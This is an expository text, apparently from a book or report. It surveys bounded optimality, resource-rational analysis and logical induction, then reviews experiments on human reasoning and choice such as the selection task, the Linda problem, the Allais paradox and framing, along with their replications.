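Simon's 1955 paper objected to the textbook account of choice and proposed a procedure that a limited agent could follow. In the simplest version, the agent divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, examines its options in turn, and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. The agent's standard for a satisfactory outcome, which Simon called the aspiration level, rises if such options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find. In one of his examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller doesn't have to know the probability of any offer or compare all the offers that might arrive.

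How well this works depends on the level. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $100,000 and $200,000, and waiting for each one costs the seller $2,000.

| Lowest acceptable price | Average sale price | Average number of offers | Average left after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $175,000 | 2 | $171,000 |
| $180,000 | $190,000 | 5 | $180,000 |
| $195,000 | $197,500 | 20 | $157,500 |

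The best possible level is $180,000. At that price, waiting for one more offer gives a 20% chance of an average improvement of $10,000, so the expected gain equals the $2,000 cost of waiting. A satisficer with this level does as well as anyone can in this problem, but finding the level requires knowing the whole range of offers, which Simon's seller does not. His rule for adjusting the level works without that knowledge, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best level.

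In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) say that satisficing describes how some real agents behave but gives no general guidance on designing agents. Theorists could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but only with the rest of the agent's design held fixed. Psychologists later took Simon's ideas in another direction with ecological rationality, which studies how well a simple rule fits the environment in which an agent uses it.

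### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four properties that a designer might want an agent to have.

| Notion | What the agent does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant | Working out that action takes time |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking | A chess program might take 10⁵⁰ times too long |
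| Metalevel rationality | For each decision, finds the best combination of computation and action | Choosing the computation also takes time, and may be harder than the original decision |
| Bounded optimality | Runs the best program that its machine can run | Somebody has to find the program |

The statistician I. J. Good proposed something close to metalevel rationality in 1971 under the name "type II rationality". Metalevel rationality leads to a regress, although it seems like the natural way to account for the time and computation that thinking takes. A chess player deciding whether to analyse one more move must estimate what the analysis is worth. Making this estimate also takes time, so the player must decide whether to make it, and so on.

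Bounded optimality stops the regress by evaluating whole programs rather than individual computations. A chess program might contain a crude rule, such as to look six moves ahead and then play. It follows the rule without calculating whether the rule is worth following, because the designer has already compared the program with others by their results over many games, taking into account the time each one uses. The agent avoids an endless calculation, but the designer, or whatever learning process produced the program, still has to spend computation searching for a good program.

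The formal definition is

l_opt = arg max(l ∈ L_M) V(l, M, E)

M is the machine and L_M is the set of all programs it can run. E is a set of environments, each with a probability. V is the expected utility, by the designer's standard, of everything that happens when program l runs on M in those environments.

A perfectly rational agent maximises the same quantity, but over every conceivable way of turning observations into actions, including ways that no program on the machine M could carry out in time. In tournament chess, a program that searches every line to the end would choose the right moves given enough time, but would lose on the clock. The bounded-optimal program is by definition one that M can run.

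### A worked example

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with an agent that has three rules for choosing an action. Rule 1 takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, rule 2 takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and rule 3 takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. At the deadline the agent acts on the best answer it has, and gets nothing if no rule has finished.

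If the agent runs the three rules in order, rule 1 finishes after 2 seconds and rule 2 after 7. The deadline has a 50% chance of falling between these times and a 30% chance of coming later, so the program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Rule 3 would take until 14 seconds, so it never finishes before the deadline. The same arithmetic gives the values of other programs.

| Program | Calculation | Value |
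|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 alone | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Rule 3 alone | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Rule 1, then rule 3 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Rule 2 alone | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rule 1, then rule 2 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

No program scores higher than 0.25. Rule 3 gives the best answers, and an agent that could run it instantly would score 0.7, but on this machine it is a poor choice because the deadline usually arrives before it finishes. If the deadline were known to be exactly 6 seconds, the best program would instead run rule 2 alone and score 0.5.

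The paper applies the same method to a simulated machine that sorts letters by reading their postcodes. Letters arrive at unpredictable times, and each has to go into a bin before the next one arrives. The designers could choose from 40 neural networks, with slower ones reading more accurately. The best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware at about six letters a minute, the rate at which both performed best. The sequence also handled greater variation in arrival times better, because a quick, rough reading was always available. This is a simulation of a narrow task, but it shows that the definition can lead to a better design.

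### Finding the best program

Russell and Subramanian give efficient methods of finding the best program among sequences of rules like these. Searching through programs in general is infeasible, because a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian think that strict bounded optimality is probably a difficult goal once designers consider a larger range of programs.

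In *Cognition and Rationality*, the philosopher António Zilhão makes a similar objection to all theories that describe people as optimising under constraints. Taking limits on time or information into account usually makes a problem harder to solve, so these theories tend to face the same intractability they were meant to overcome. He quotes the psychologist John Anderson, a leading advocate of one such theory, who admitted in 1991 that tractability was its major complication.

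The objection refutes the idea that a limited agent calculates its own optimal program. It is weaker if the optimum serves only as a reference point, since an outside analyst can use a standard that the agent never computes. Anderson took this approach and held that his kind of analysis should specify what a system does, but not how the system computes it. However, evolution and machine learning are also searches with limited resources. Neither is guaranteed to find the best program, so an analyst cannot assume that a brain or a trained machine is bounded-optimal just because evolution or training selected it for good performance.

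One response is to ask for less. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine k times faster or larger, it does at least as well in the worst case as any other program does on the original machine, for all sufficiently complex problems:

V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E) for every program l′ and every n above some n₀

Here V* is the program's worst result in any environment of complexity n, and k is the same for all problems. Computer scientists similarly rate a sorting method by how fast its running time grows and ignore small differences in speed.

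With this looser standard, one program can suit many deadlines. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4 and 8, and so on. With the three rules, it first does nothing, then runs rule 1 twice, then runs rule 3. On a machine four times faster, rule 3 finishes within 4 seconds, while the original machine needs 7 seconds just to complete rules 1 and 2. The designer no longer has to know when deadlines will arrive, but needs a faster machine. The standard is only useful if k is small. AIXItl's generality also multiplies its computation time by a fixed factor, but that factor is 2^l.

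### Putting a price on thought

In psychology, the closest relative of bounded optimality is resource-rational analysis, which explains a mental process as the best use of limited computation. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best strategy for a given brain in a given environment as

h* = arg max(h ∈ H_B) { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)] }

H_B is the set of strategies that brain B can carry out. The first term is the expected utility of the result, and the second is the expected cost of reaching it. This cost depends on the time t_h that the strategy takes, the mental resources ρ that it ties up and the opportunity cost λ of those resources, which reflects what else the mind could have done with them. Bounded optimality is defined for a whole program over a lifetime, whereas this formula is usually applied to one task at a time, with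 λ representing all the other uses of the mind's resources.

Edward Vul and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, used this kind of reasoning to study how many possibilities a person should imagine before deciding. Suppose someone has to choose between two answers, A and B, and earns $1 for the right one. She imagines a few outcomes, called samples, and chooses the answer that is right in most of them. In each sample, A is right with the same probability as in reality. Across many such problems, that probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The table gives her average result for different prices per sample.

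| Samples | Chance of being right | Net gain at 1 cent per sample | Net gain at 3 cents per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0 cents | 50.0 cents |
| 1 | 66.7% | 65.7 cents | 63.7 cents |
| 3 | 70.0% | 67.0 cents | 61.0 cents |
| 5 | 71.4% | 66.4 cents | 56.4 cents |

Even with unlimited free samples, she would be right only 75% of the time, because the outcomes are uncertain. The first sample brings her two thirds of the way from guessing to this maximum. An even number of samples is never worth buying, because ties leave her no more accurate than she would be with one fewer. At 3 cents per sample, her best policy is to buy one. When an answer has a 70% chance of being right, she then chooses it only 70% of the time. This would look like an elementary mistake to an observer, since always choosing that answer would earn more per problem, but her policy is optimal once the price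 of the samples is included.

It is easy to explain too much behaviour in this way. At 20 cents per sample she should guess, and at a tenth of a cent she should take 13 samples. An observer who knows only how she behaves can therefore often find a price that makes her behaviour optimal. This resembles Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, except that here the observer chooses the cost instead of the utility function.

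The modeller can avoid this problem by setting the costs before looking at the behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths ask the modeller to state the problem, the available strategies and their costs, derive the best strategy and only then compare it with data. If the two do not match, the modeller revises the assumptions and tries again. Revision restores some of the modeller's freedom to fit the data, so the strongest tests apply costs measured in one task to another. In the example, a price of 3 cents implies that raising the prize from $1 to $10 should raise the best number of samples from one to seven. If she still takes one sample, that is evidence against the explanation, and picking a new price for each prize would not explain her behaviour.

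### Reasoning without knowing all the mathematics

A reasoner with limited computation is also uncertain about facts that logic settles, such as the remote digit of π in Savage's betting example. Standard probability theory assumes that reasoners have no such uncertainty, an assumption called logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to relax it, including an index that measures how incoherent an agent's probabilities are.

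*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) addresses the problem as part of agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies idealised agents mathematically. It describes a market in tickets that pay $1 if a mathematical statement is true, like the tickets in a Dutch book. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices. Each day a theorem prover settles a few more statements, and the reasoner updates all its prices.

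The classical Dutch book argument requires that no bookmaker can profit from the reasoner's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this to bookmakers with limited computing power. They require that no trader who can calculate its trades reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a particular digit of π is a 7, and the reasoner keeps pricing such tickets at 20 cents for a series of digits too remote for anyone to compute quickly. If the digits behave like random ones, a simple trader could keep selling tickets and gain about 10 cents on each, on average. To avoid this, the reasoner's price must settle near 10 cents, which is a sensible probability even though each digit has a definite value.

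"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm that meets its criterion. Each day the algorithm considers a longer list of possible traders, limits their budgets and finds prices at which their combined trades cannot make much money. It is computable, unlike AIXI, but far too slow for practical use. Its guarantees concern the long run and give little information about how good the prices are on any particular day.

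Logical induction deals with beliefs, whereas *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, 2023) deals with choices. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions and considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and predict its reward. A rational agent must not keep overestimating its rewards. It must also test, infinitely often, every efficiently computable hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent expects, unless the hypothesis's predictions prove too high. Offered a choice between 40 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a remote digit of π is even, such an agent learns to take the ticket, because a hypothesis that predicts 50 cents is right on average, while one that predicts 90 cents soon loses its influence.

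AIXItl requires a proof that a program never overestimates its reward. This theory relies on the program's track record instead, which is much closer to how a real agent could learn whom to trust. The theory also covers agents whose opponents can predict them, where logical omniscience can produce contradictions. But a track record requires repeated trials, so the theory offers little protection in a case like Hutter's heaven and hell, where the first mistake is permanent, as it might be in an AGI's most important decisions.

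### A model between the human and the ideal

These theories disagree about what a limited agent should optimise, but most define good performance relative to the agent's resources. The bounded agent is therefore a third model, different from the rational-agent model because its best behaviour depends on the machine, and from the human model because the machine need not have human limits. A brain and a data centre differ in memory, speed and communication, so a shortcut that suits one may be inefficient in the other. Some researchers accept the limits but do not try to optimise within them. Pei Wang's reasoning system NARS, for instance, is designed on the assumption that knowledge and resources are always insufficient, but it does not search for a best program.

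Limited computation can also change an agent's behavior in ways that an analyst would miss by modeling it as an ideal agent that makes random mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they play a fixed number of rounds, perfectly rational players betray each other every time, because betrayal is best in the last round, which makes it best in the round before that, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by the mathematician Abraham Neyman, who showed that players with a limited number of internal states can sustain cooperation almost throughout.

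Deciding how much an AI agent should compute is already a practical problem. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent as something that pursues a goal under bounded resources, and lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of deployed systems. A designer can apply the bounded model to this problem by scoring each program on what it achieves, subtracting a penalty for the computation it uses, and comparing the results.

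Predicting with the model is harder. An analyst needs to know the machine, the likely environments, the goal and the programs that training could plausibly find, and even then the best program may be too complicated to derive. Some predictions need less detail. If computers become faster, a bounded agent should do more computation for decisions where it improves the result, and the agent should approach the ideal faster in some tasks than in others. For example, computers can play any chess endgame with seven or fewer pieces perfectly by looking up the answer in stored tables, but even a machine a hundred times faster would have no realistic chance of factoring a large RSA key with the best known methods for ordinary computers.

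## Experiments on human reasoning and choice

An agent with limited computation will sometimes give a wrong answer because finding a better one would take more computation than it is worth. Psychologists have recorded many human errors since the 1960s, and four experiments have persuaded researchers that human thinking departs from logic, probability theory and expected utility. It is less clear whether the subjects reasoned badly, saved effort sensibly or answered a different question from the one the experimenter had in mind. Anyone who uses the human model of AGI needs to know which, because an error that any limited agent would make is evidence about future machines, while a quirk of the human brain may not be.

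### The selection task

In the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966, the experimenter lays out four cards showing D, K, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter claims that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and asks which cards the subject must turn over to find out whether this is true of these four cards.

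The answer is D and 7. Only a card with a D on one side and a number other than 3 on the other would break the rule, and either of these cards could be one. The 3 card cannot break it, because the rule allows other letters to have a 3. In *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem*, Wason and Shapiro (1971) pooled the choices of 128 students in four earlier experiments of this form.

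| Cards chosen, or their equivalents | Students |
|---|---|
| D and 3 | 59 |
| D alone | 42 |
| D, 3 and 7 | 9 |
| D and 7 (correct) | 5 |
| Any other choice | 13 |

Practice helped little. In one experiment, 24 undergraduates first worked through 24 cards, either turning each over and judging it against the rule or naming something on the back that would confirm or break the rule. Only 7 of them then solved the task. Familiar material seemed to help much more. Wason and Shapiro gave 16 students the version with letters and numbers. Another 16 got a claim about the experimenter's travels, "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car", with cards reading Manchester, Leeds, Car and Train. Two students solved the letters and numbers version, and ten solved the travel version.

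That difference looks smaller in a larger body of evidence. In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) collected 228 experiments and compared how often subjects made each of the four choices listed above.

| Kind of rule | Experiments | Correct choices, as a share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, such as letters and numbers | 104 | 19% |
| Everyday, such as towns and transport | 44 | 29% |
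| Deontic, about what people may do | 80 | 64% |

The shares exclude subjects who made rarer choices, so the proportion of all subjects who were right is lower. A typical deontic rule is that beer drinkers must be over 19, and subjects have to pick out people who might be breaking it. Part of the improvement may come from this change of question, because the original version leaves subjects to work out that they should look for rule-breakers. Ragni and colleagues count at least 15 theories of the task and admit that having so many after half a century is an embarrassment.

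### The Linda problem

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to read a short description of a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and bright. As a student, she studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. The subjects then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

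Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. If 1,000 women fit her description and 20 of them are bank tellers, at most 20 are feminist bank tellers. Yet Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999) report in *Reason and Rationality* that 89% of people with no training in statistics ranked the feminist bank teller statement as more probable, as did 85% of graduate students in decision science at Stanford's business school. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how closely Linda resembles the typical member of each group and report the resemblance as a probability.

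In a companion to the Linda problem, published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students chose a sequence of colors and could win $25 if it appeared anywhere in 20 rolls. The options included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the front. Whenever the longer sequence appears, the shorter one appears inside it, so choosing the longer one is a dominated strategy. About two thirds of the students chose it, apparently because the extra green made it seem more typical of a mostly green die.

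### The Allais paradox

The economist Maurice Allais published the original version of his problem in 1953. Suppose an organiser draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and each gamble pays the following amounts in francs.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| B | 100 million | 500 million | Nothing |
| C | Nothing | 100 million | 100 million |
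| D | Nothing | 500 million | Nothing |

People usually prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D to C, because five times the prize seems to outweigh a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower. These preferences violate the independence axiom, under which mixing the same third prize into two options must leave their order unchanged. The proof uses another gamble, K, which gives a 10/11 chance of 500 million and otherwise nothing.

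1. A is an 11% chance of receiving 100 million mixed with an 89% chance of receiving 100 million. B is an 11% chance of playing K mixed with the same 89% chance of 100 million. By independence, anyone who prefers A to B must prefer 100 million for certain to K.
2. C is an 11% chance of receiving 100 million mixed with an 89% chance of nothing. D is an 11% chance of playing K mixed with the same 89% chance of nothing. By independence, anyone who prefers D to C must prefer K to 100 million for certain.
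3. Nobody can prefer each of two things to the other, so the usual choices are inconsistent with independence.

A person who maximizes expected utility cannot prefer both A to B and D to C, however cautious they are. The first preference requires 0.11 × U(100 million) to exceed 0.10 × U(500 million) + 0.01 × U(nothing), and the second requires the opposite.

Kahneman and Tversky ran a version with smaller, imaginary sums on 72 people in 1979. Of these, 82% preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the experimenters removed the shared 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, 83% preferred the 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The same people faced both problems, and 61% made this inconsistent pair of choices.

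Some people stand by their choices even after seeing the proof. They may reason that drawing ticket 100 after turning down a certain fortune would be worse than simply winning nothing. If that regret counts as part of the outcome, independence no longer applies in the same way and the inconsistency disappears. The same difficulty arose with the traveller who flew to Paris and back. Savage made the usual choices when he first met the problem, but changed his mind after laying the gambles out by ticket, as above.

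### The disease problem

In a 1981 framing experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Each group chose between two programmes.

| Group | Safe programme | Risky programme | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 students | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 72% chose the safe programme |
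| 155 students | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% chose the risky programme |

The numbers of deaths are the same in both rows, but the share of students choosing the safe programme fell from 72% to 22% when the wording changed. Each student saw only one row, so no individual contradicted himself. However, if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they seen the other version.

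Framing is a more basic problem for expected utility than Allais's gambles. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms presuppose that an agent's attitude to a lottery does not depend on its description. A person who likes a programme under one description and dislikes it under another lacks the kind of preferences the axioms govern.

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes both results. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, such as their current situation, and give losses more weight than equal gains. They also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The step from 99% to certainty therefore matters more to them than the step from 10% to 11%, which produces Allais's pattern. People are cautious when choosing between ways to save lives, which they see as gains, but they gamble to avoid deaths, which they see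 as losses.

### Replications

These findings have held up better than many in psychology. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting the sums for local currencies. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, though the effects were often weaker.

Incomplete wording seems to enlarge the framing effect without being its only cause. In the disease problem, the description of the safe programme states that 200 people will be saved but leaves out the other 400. A reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and the other wording to mean that at least 400 will die. On that reading the two safe programmes differ, and it makes sense to prefer the first. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou,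 2024), listed in FORRT's atlas of replications, attributes part of the effect to mismatched descriptions of this kind. DeKay then repeated the experiment with 1,697 people, 477 of whom chose between completely described options. The 2026 paper, also listed by FORRT, gives the conclusion in its title, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*.

The record for Linda is more mixed. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, offered subjects small payments for a correct answer and found significantly fewer errors than Tversky and Kahneman had. Errors fell sharply when subjects could discuss the problem, especially in groups of three. A preregistered replication with 1,032 participants again found the fallacy for Linda, but not for a second character called James. So the fallacy is real, but it depends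 on the character described and the conditions in which people answer.

Evidence that people violate transitivity is much weaker. Tversky reported in 1969 that some people's choices between gambles form cycles, and others later reported similar results. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered his data and those of more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Their central point is that someone whose tastes vary can choose A over B, B over C and C over A most of the time, even if their preferences are transitive at every moment.

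| Mood | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Onion | Pineapple | Mushroom |
| 2 | Pineapple | Mushroom | Onion |
| 3 | Mushroom | Onion | Pineapple |

Over many days she chooses onion over pineapple two thirds of the time, pineapple over mushroom two thirds of the time and mushroom over onion two thirds of the time. Her totals form a cycle, like the preferences of the three-member company board, although each day's ranking is transitive. A stricter test adds the three proportions. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so no mixture of transitive rankings can give a sum above 2. Here the sum is exactly 2, so shifting moods could explain her choices. If she had made each choice 80% of the time, the sum would be 2.4, and shifting moods could not explain it.

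Regenwetter and colleagues used tests of this kind and found that the data from many supposed demonstrations of intransitive preferences are consistent with transitive ones. The test is lenient because it allows a person to switch between any mix of transitive rankings, so passing it does not prove that nobody ever has cyclic preferences. The results do suggest that people are less prone to cycles than the pizza eater in the money pump. People seem to violate independence much more often than transitivity.

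### Different questions

A wrong answer shows an error of reasoning only if the subject was trying to answer the experimenter's question. In the selection task, the subjects may have been testing a different kind of claim from the one the experimenters intended. Wason and Shapiro told them that the rule applied only to the four cards, but suspected that some treated the cards as a sample from a larger collection.

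If so, turning over the 3 could be the better choice. Suppose there are 1,000 cards, of which ten have a D and ten have a 3, and the subject wonders whether every D goes with a 3 or whether letters and numbers are unrelated. If the rule holds, every 3 has a D behind it. If they are unrelated, only about one 3 in 100 does, so turning over a single 3 almost settles the matter. Turning over a 7 will probably reveal nothing useful, because a 7 has a D behind it only 1% of the time if letters and numbers are unrelated, and never if the rule holds. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater built a theory of the task on this idea in 1994. This example favours their theory because the idea works when the things in the rule are rare, but many everyday rules do concern rare things.

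Abdel-Fattah, Besold and colleagues (2012), in *Rationality-Guided AGI as Cognitive Systems*, blame a mutual misunderstanding. The psychologist expects deduction from fixed premises, while the subject, like the NARS reasoning system, weighs evidence for and against a claim. They conclude that the experiments show at most that people are neither deduction machines nor probability calculators. This reading explains why people do better once they see what the experimenter wants. It fits less well with one of Wason's subjects, quoted by Nautilus, who was "very unhappy" with his original choice but said he would make it again.

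Misreading cannot fully explain people's answers about Linda. They may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist" when the list also mentions a feminist bank teller, but Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy* describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman that removed this contrast. Each of the 86 subjects saw a list of five statements that included only one of the two. Those who saw the feminist bank teller statement ranked it 3.3 on average, and those who saw the plain bank teller statement ranked it 4.4, where 1 is the most probable.

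The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raised a different objection, that "probable" has several meanings and subjects might take it to mean "plausible". The die experiment avoids this problem because students were choosing a bet. Asking how many women out of a given number fit each statement also avoids it, and often reduces the error. Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about how much, so in 2001 they ran a joint experiment with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They also tested whether people misread "feminists and bank tellers" as everyone in either group. The replication with 1,032 participants repeated this experiment. For Linda, participants committed the fallacy when estimating frequencies, and there was no sign that the ambiguity of "and" was responsible.

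### Natural frequencies and ecological rationality

Gigerenzer argues more broadly that experimenters present information in forms that the mind does not handle well. One of his main examples is a medical problem that Casscells and colleagues put to staff and students at Harvard Medical School in 1978. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? Samuels and colleagues report that only 18% gave an answer close to the correct 2%, while 45% said 95%.

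Probability theory reaches the answer through Bayes' rule. Assuming that the test detects every real case, which the question does not mention, the calculation is

P(disease, given a positive result) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

Natural frequencies express the same problem in simple counts of people. Of 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, about 50 also test positive. So about 51 people test positive, of whom 1, or roughly 2%, is ill. Counting removes most of the multiplication and shows that the healthy people with positive results far outnumber the sick ones.

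Counting also removes an ambiguity. A reader could take "a false positive rate of 5%" to mean that 5% of positive results are false, in which case 95% would be the right answer. The original wording may therefore have misled some of the doctors.

When the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave students a version of the problem stated in frequencies, 76% answered correctly. That result was unusually good. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that natural frequencies improved average performance on such problems from 4% to about 24%, which means most people still answered incorrectly.

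Ecological rationality applies similar reasoning to rules for making decisions. It judges a rule by its fit with the environment rather than its agreement with logic or probability theory. Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein asked students in Chicago and Germany whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. In Chicago, 62% correctly chose San Diego. All the German students did, though many had never heard of San Antonio. They could choose the city whose name they recognised, a rule the Americans could not use.

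To see when this works, suppose a quiz asks which of two cities is larger, with pairs drawn from 100 cities. A person who recognises only one of the two names chooses that city and is right 80% of the time. She guesses when she recognises neither, and is right 60% of the time when she recognises both. If she recognises 50 cities, she will get 68% of the questions right, compared with 60% for someone who recognises all 100. If fame were unrelated to size, the recognised city would be the larger one only half the time, and her score would fall to about 52%. She reasons the same way in both quizzes, so an observer cannot judge her reasoning without knowing whether larger cities are more likely to be recognised.

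The approach also affects how to interpret evidence of overconfidence. Samuels and colleagues report that when people say they are 100% sure of their answers to hard general-knowledge questions, they are typically right about 80% of the time. Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting suspected that experimenters were choosing questions on which normally reliable clues fail. In 1991 they instead asked about German cities chosen at random, and the overconfidence almost disappeared.

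This does not make every shortcut sensible. A defender of human reasoning can nearly always find some environment in which a given rule would do well, just as a modeller can often find an assumption about the effort of thinking that makes behaviour optimal. The claim that a rule suits its environment is informative only when someone measures the environment first, as researchers did by sampling cities at random. It also does not justify the bet on the coloured die, because the longer sequence cannot be more likely than the shorter one in any environment.

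### Anomalies without risk

Some anomalies in choice may have little to do with attitudes to risk. Prospect theory predicts that people will pay more than $2.50 for a 10% chance of $25 and less than $22.50 for a 90% chance. For losses the pattern reverses, and people overpay to avoid an unlikely loss but gamble on a likely one. Economists have often treated this "fourfold pattern" as a matter of taste.

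*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compares how people value lotteries with how they value riskless versions of them. Subjects see a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 each and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery, a computer opens one box at random and pays the subject what is inside. In the riskless version, called a "mirror", the subject receives the average of all the boxes, which here is $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values the mirror at a different amount is making a mistake.

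People valued the two versions almost identically. The main experiment had 184 participants, and other experiments brought the total to 673. The fourfold pattern was on average 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. An apparent extra dislike of losses was 80% as strong in the mirrors, even though they could not produce a loss unless the subject made an unusual choice. People who showed the pattern strongly in one version tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.62), and only 14% showed it for lotteries alone. Oprea concluded that people struggle to work out what a complicated option is worth, and that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk comes from this difficulty.

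If he is right, a machine that can average 100 numbers need not share these anomalies. But in a comment on *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argue that the instructions confused people. Three quarters of the participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

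Confusion could also produce the pattern by itself. A confused participant who picks an amount at random between $0 and $25 will pay $12.50 on average for either set of boxes, which is $10 too much when the right value is $2.50 and $10 too little when it is $22.50. A post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, reports that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent valuations, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

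Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, and that mistakes became rarer with each question. Even among participants who made no mistakes, average valuations of the mirrors departed from the correct values in the direction of prospect theory, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained. The median does not show this, because it can equal the correct value even if many people's answers are far from it. But a minority answering at random would shift the average in the same direction. In a revised abstract, circulated by Wu (2025) in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, the critics say that random answers could also create the correlation.

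A choice between two options should be a cleaner test, because there is no scale on which answers can cluster towards the middle. Such tests have so far given conflicting results. Oprea's original paper cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose almost identically between lotteries and between mirrors. According to Data Colada, Wu's experiment found large differences. With lotteries, participants were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, but with mirrors they showed no such difference.

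In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) argues that Oprea's results support prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never presented the pattern as rational. They derived it from general features of perception, such as how people judge brightness or temperature relative to what they are used to, so they would have expected to find it in choices that involve no risk. In a reply to Data Colada, Oprea also denies wanting to replace prospect theory and says the question is what the theory describes.

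Oprea's experiments show that the pattern can arise without risk, at least when the task is hard to follow, but they do not yet show that the same mistakes explain the older results. In Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais problem, people simply chose between two options, so random answers would have pushed each result towards 50%. Random answering therefore cannot explain majorities of 82% and 83%.

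### Separating limits from slips

Samuels and colleagues borrow the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. A tired speaker may garble a sentence even though she knows the grammar of her language. On the most pessimistic view of the experiments, people make reasoning errors because they lack the underlying rules of logic and probability and have only shortcuts. A single wrong answer could be a slip or a sign that the rules are missing. To tell which, an experimenter has to change the conditions and see whether the error persists.

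The selection task gives some evidence against the pessimistic view of human reasoning. People who can work out that they should check the beer drinker and the under-age customer can use the logic the cards require, at least in a familiar setting. Answers to the Linda problem also improve after a conversation, which suggests that many people can apply the conjunction rule once somebody points it out. Overconfidence on difficult questions is harder to correct, since neither warnings nor prizes for accuracy reduce it much.

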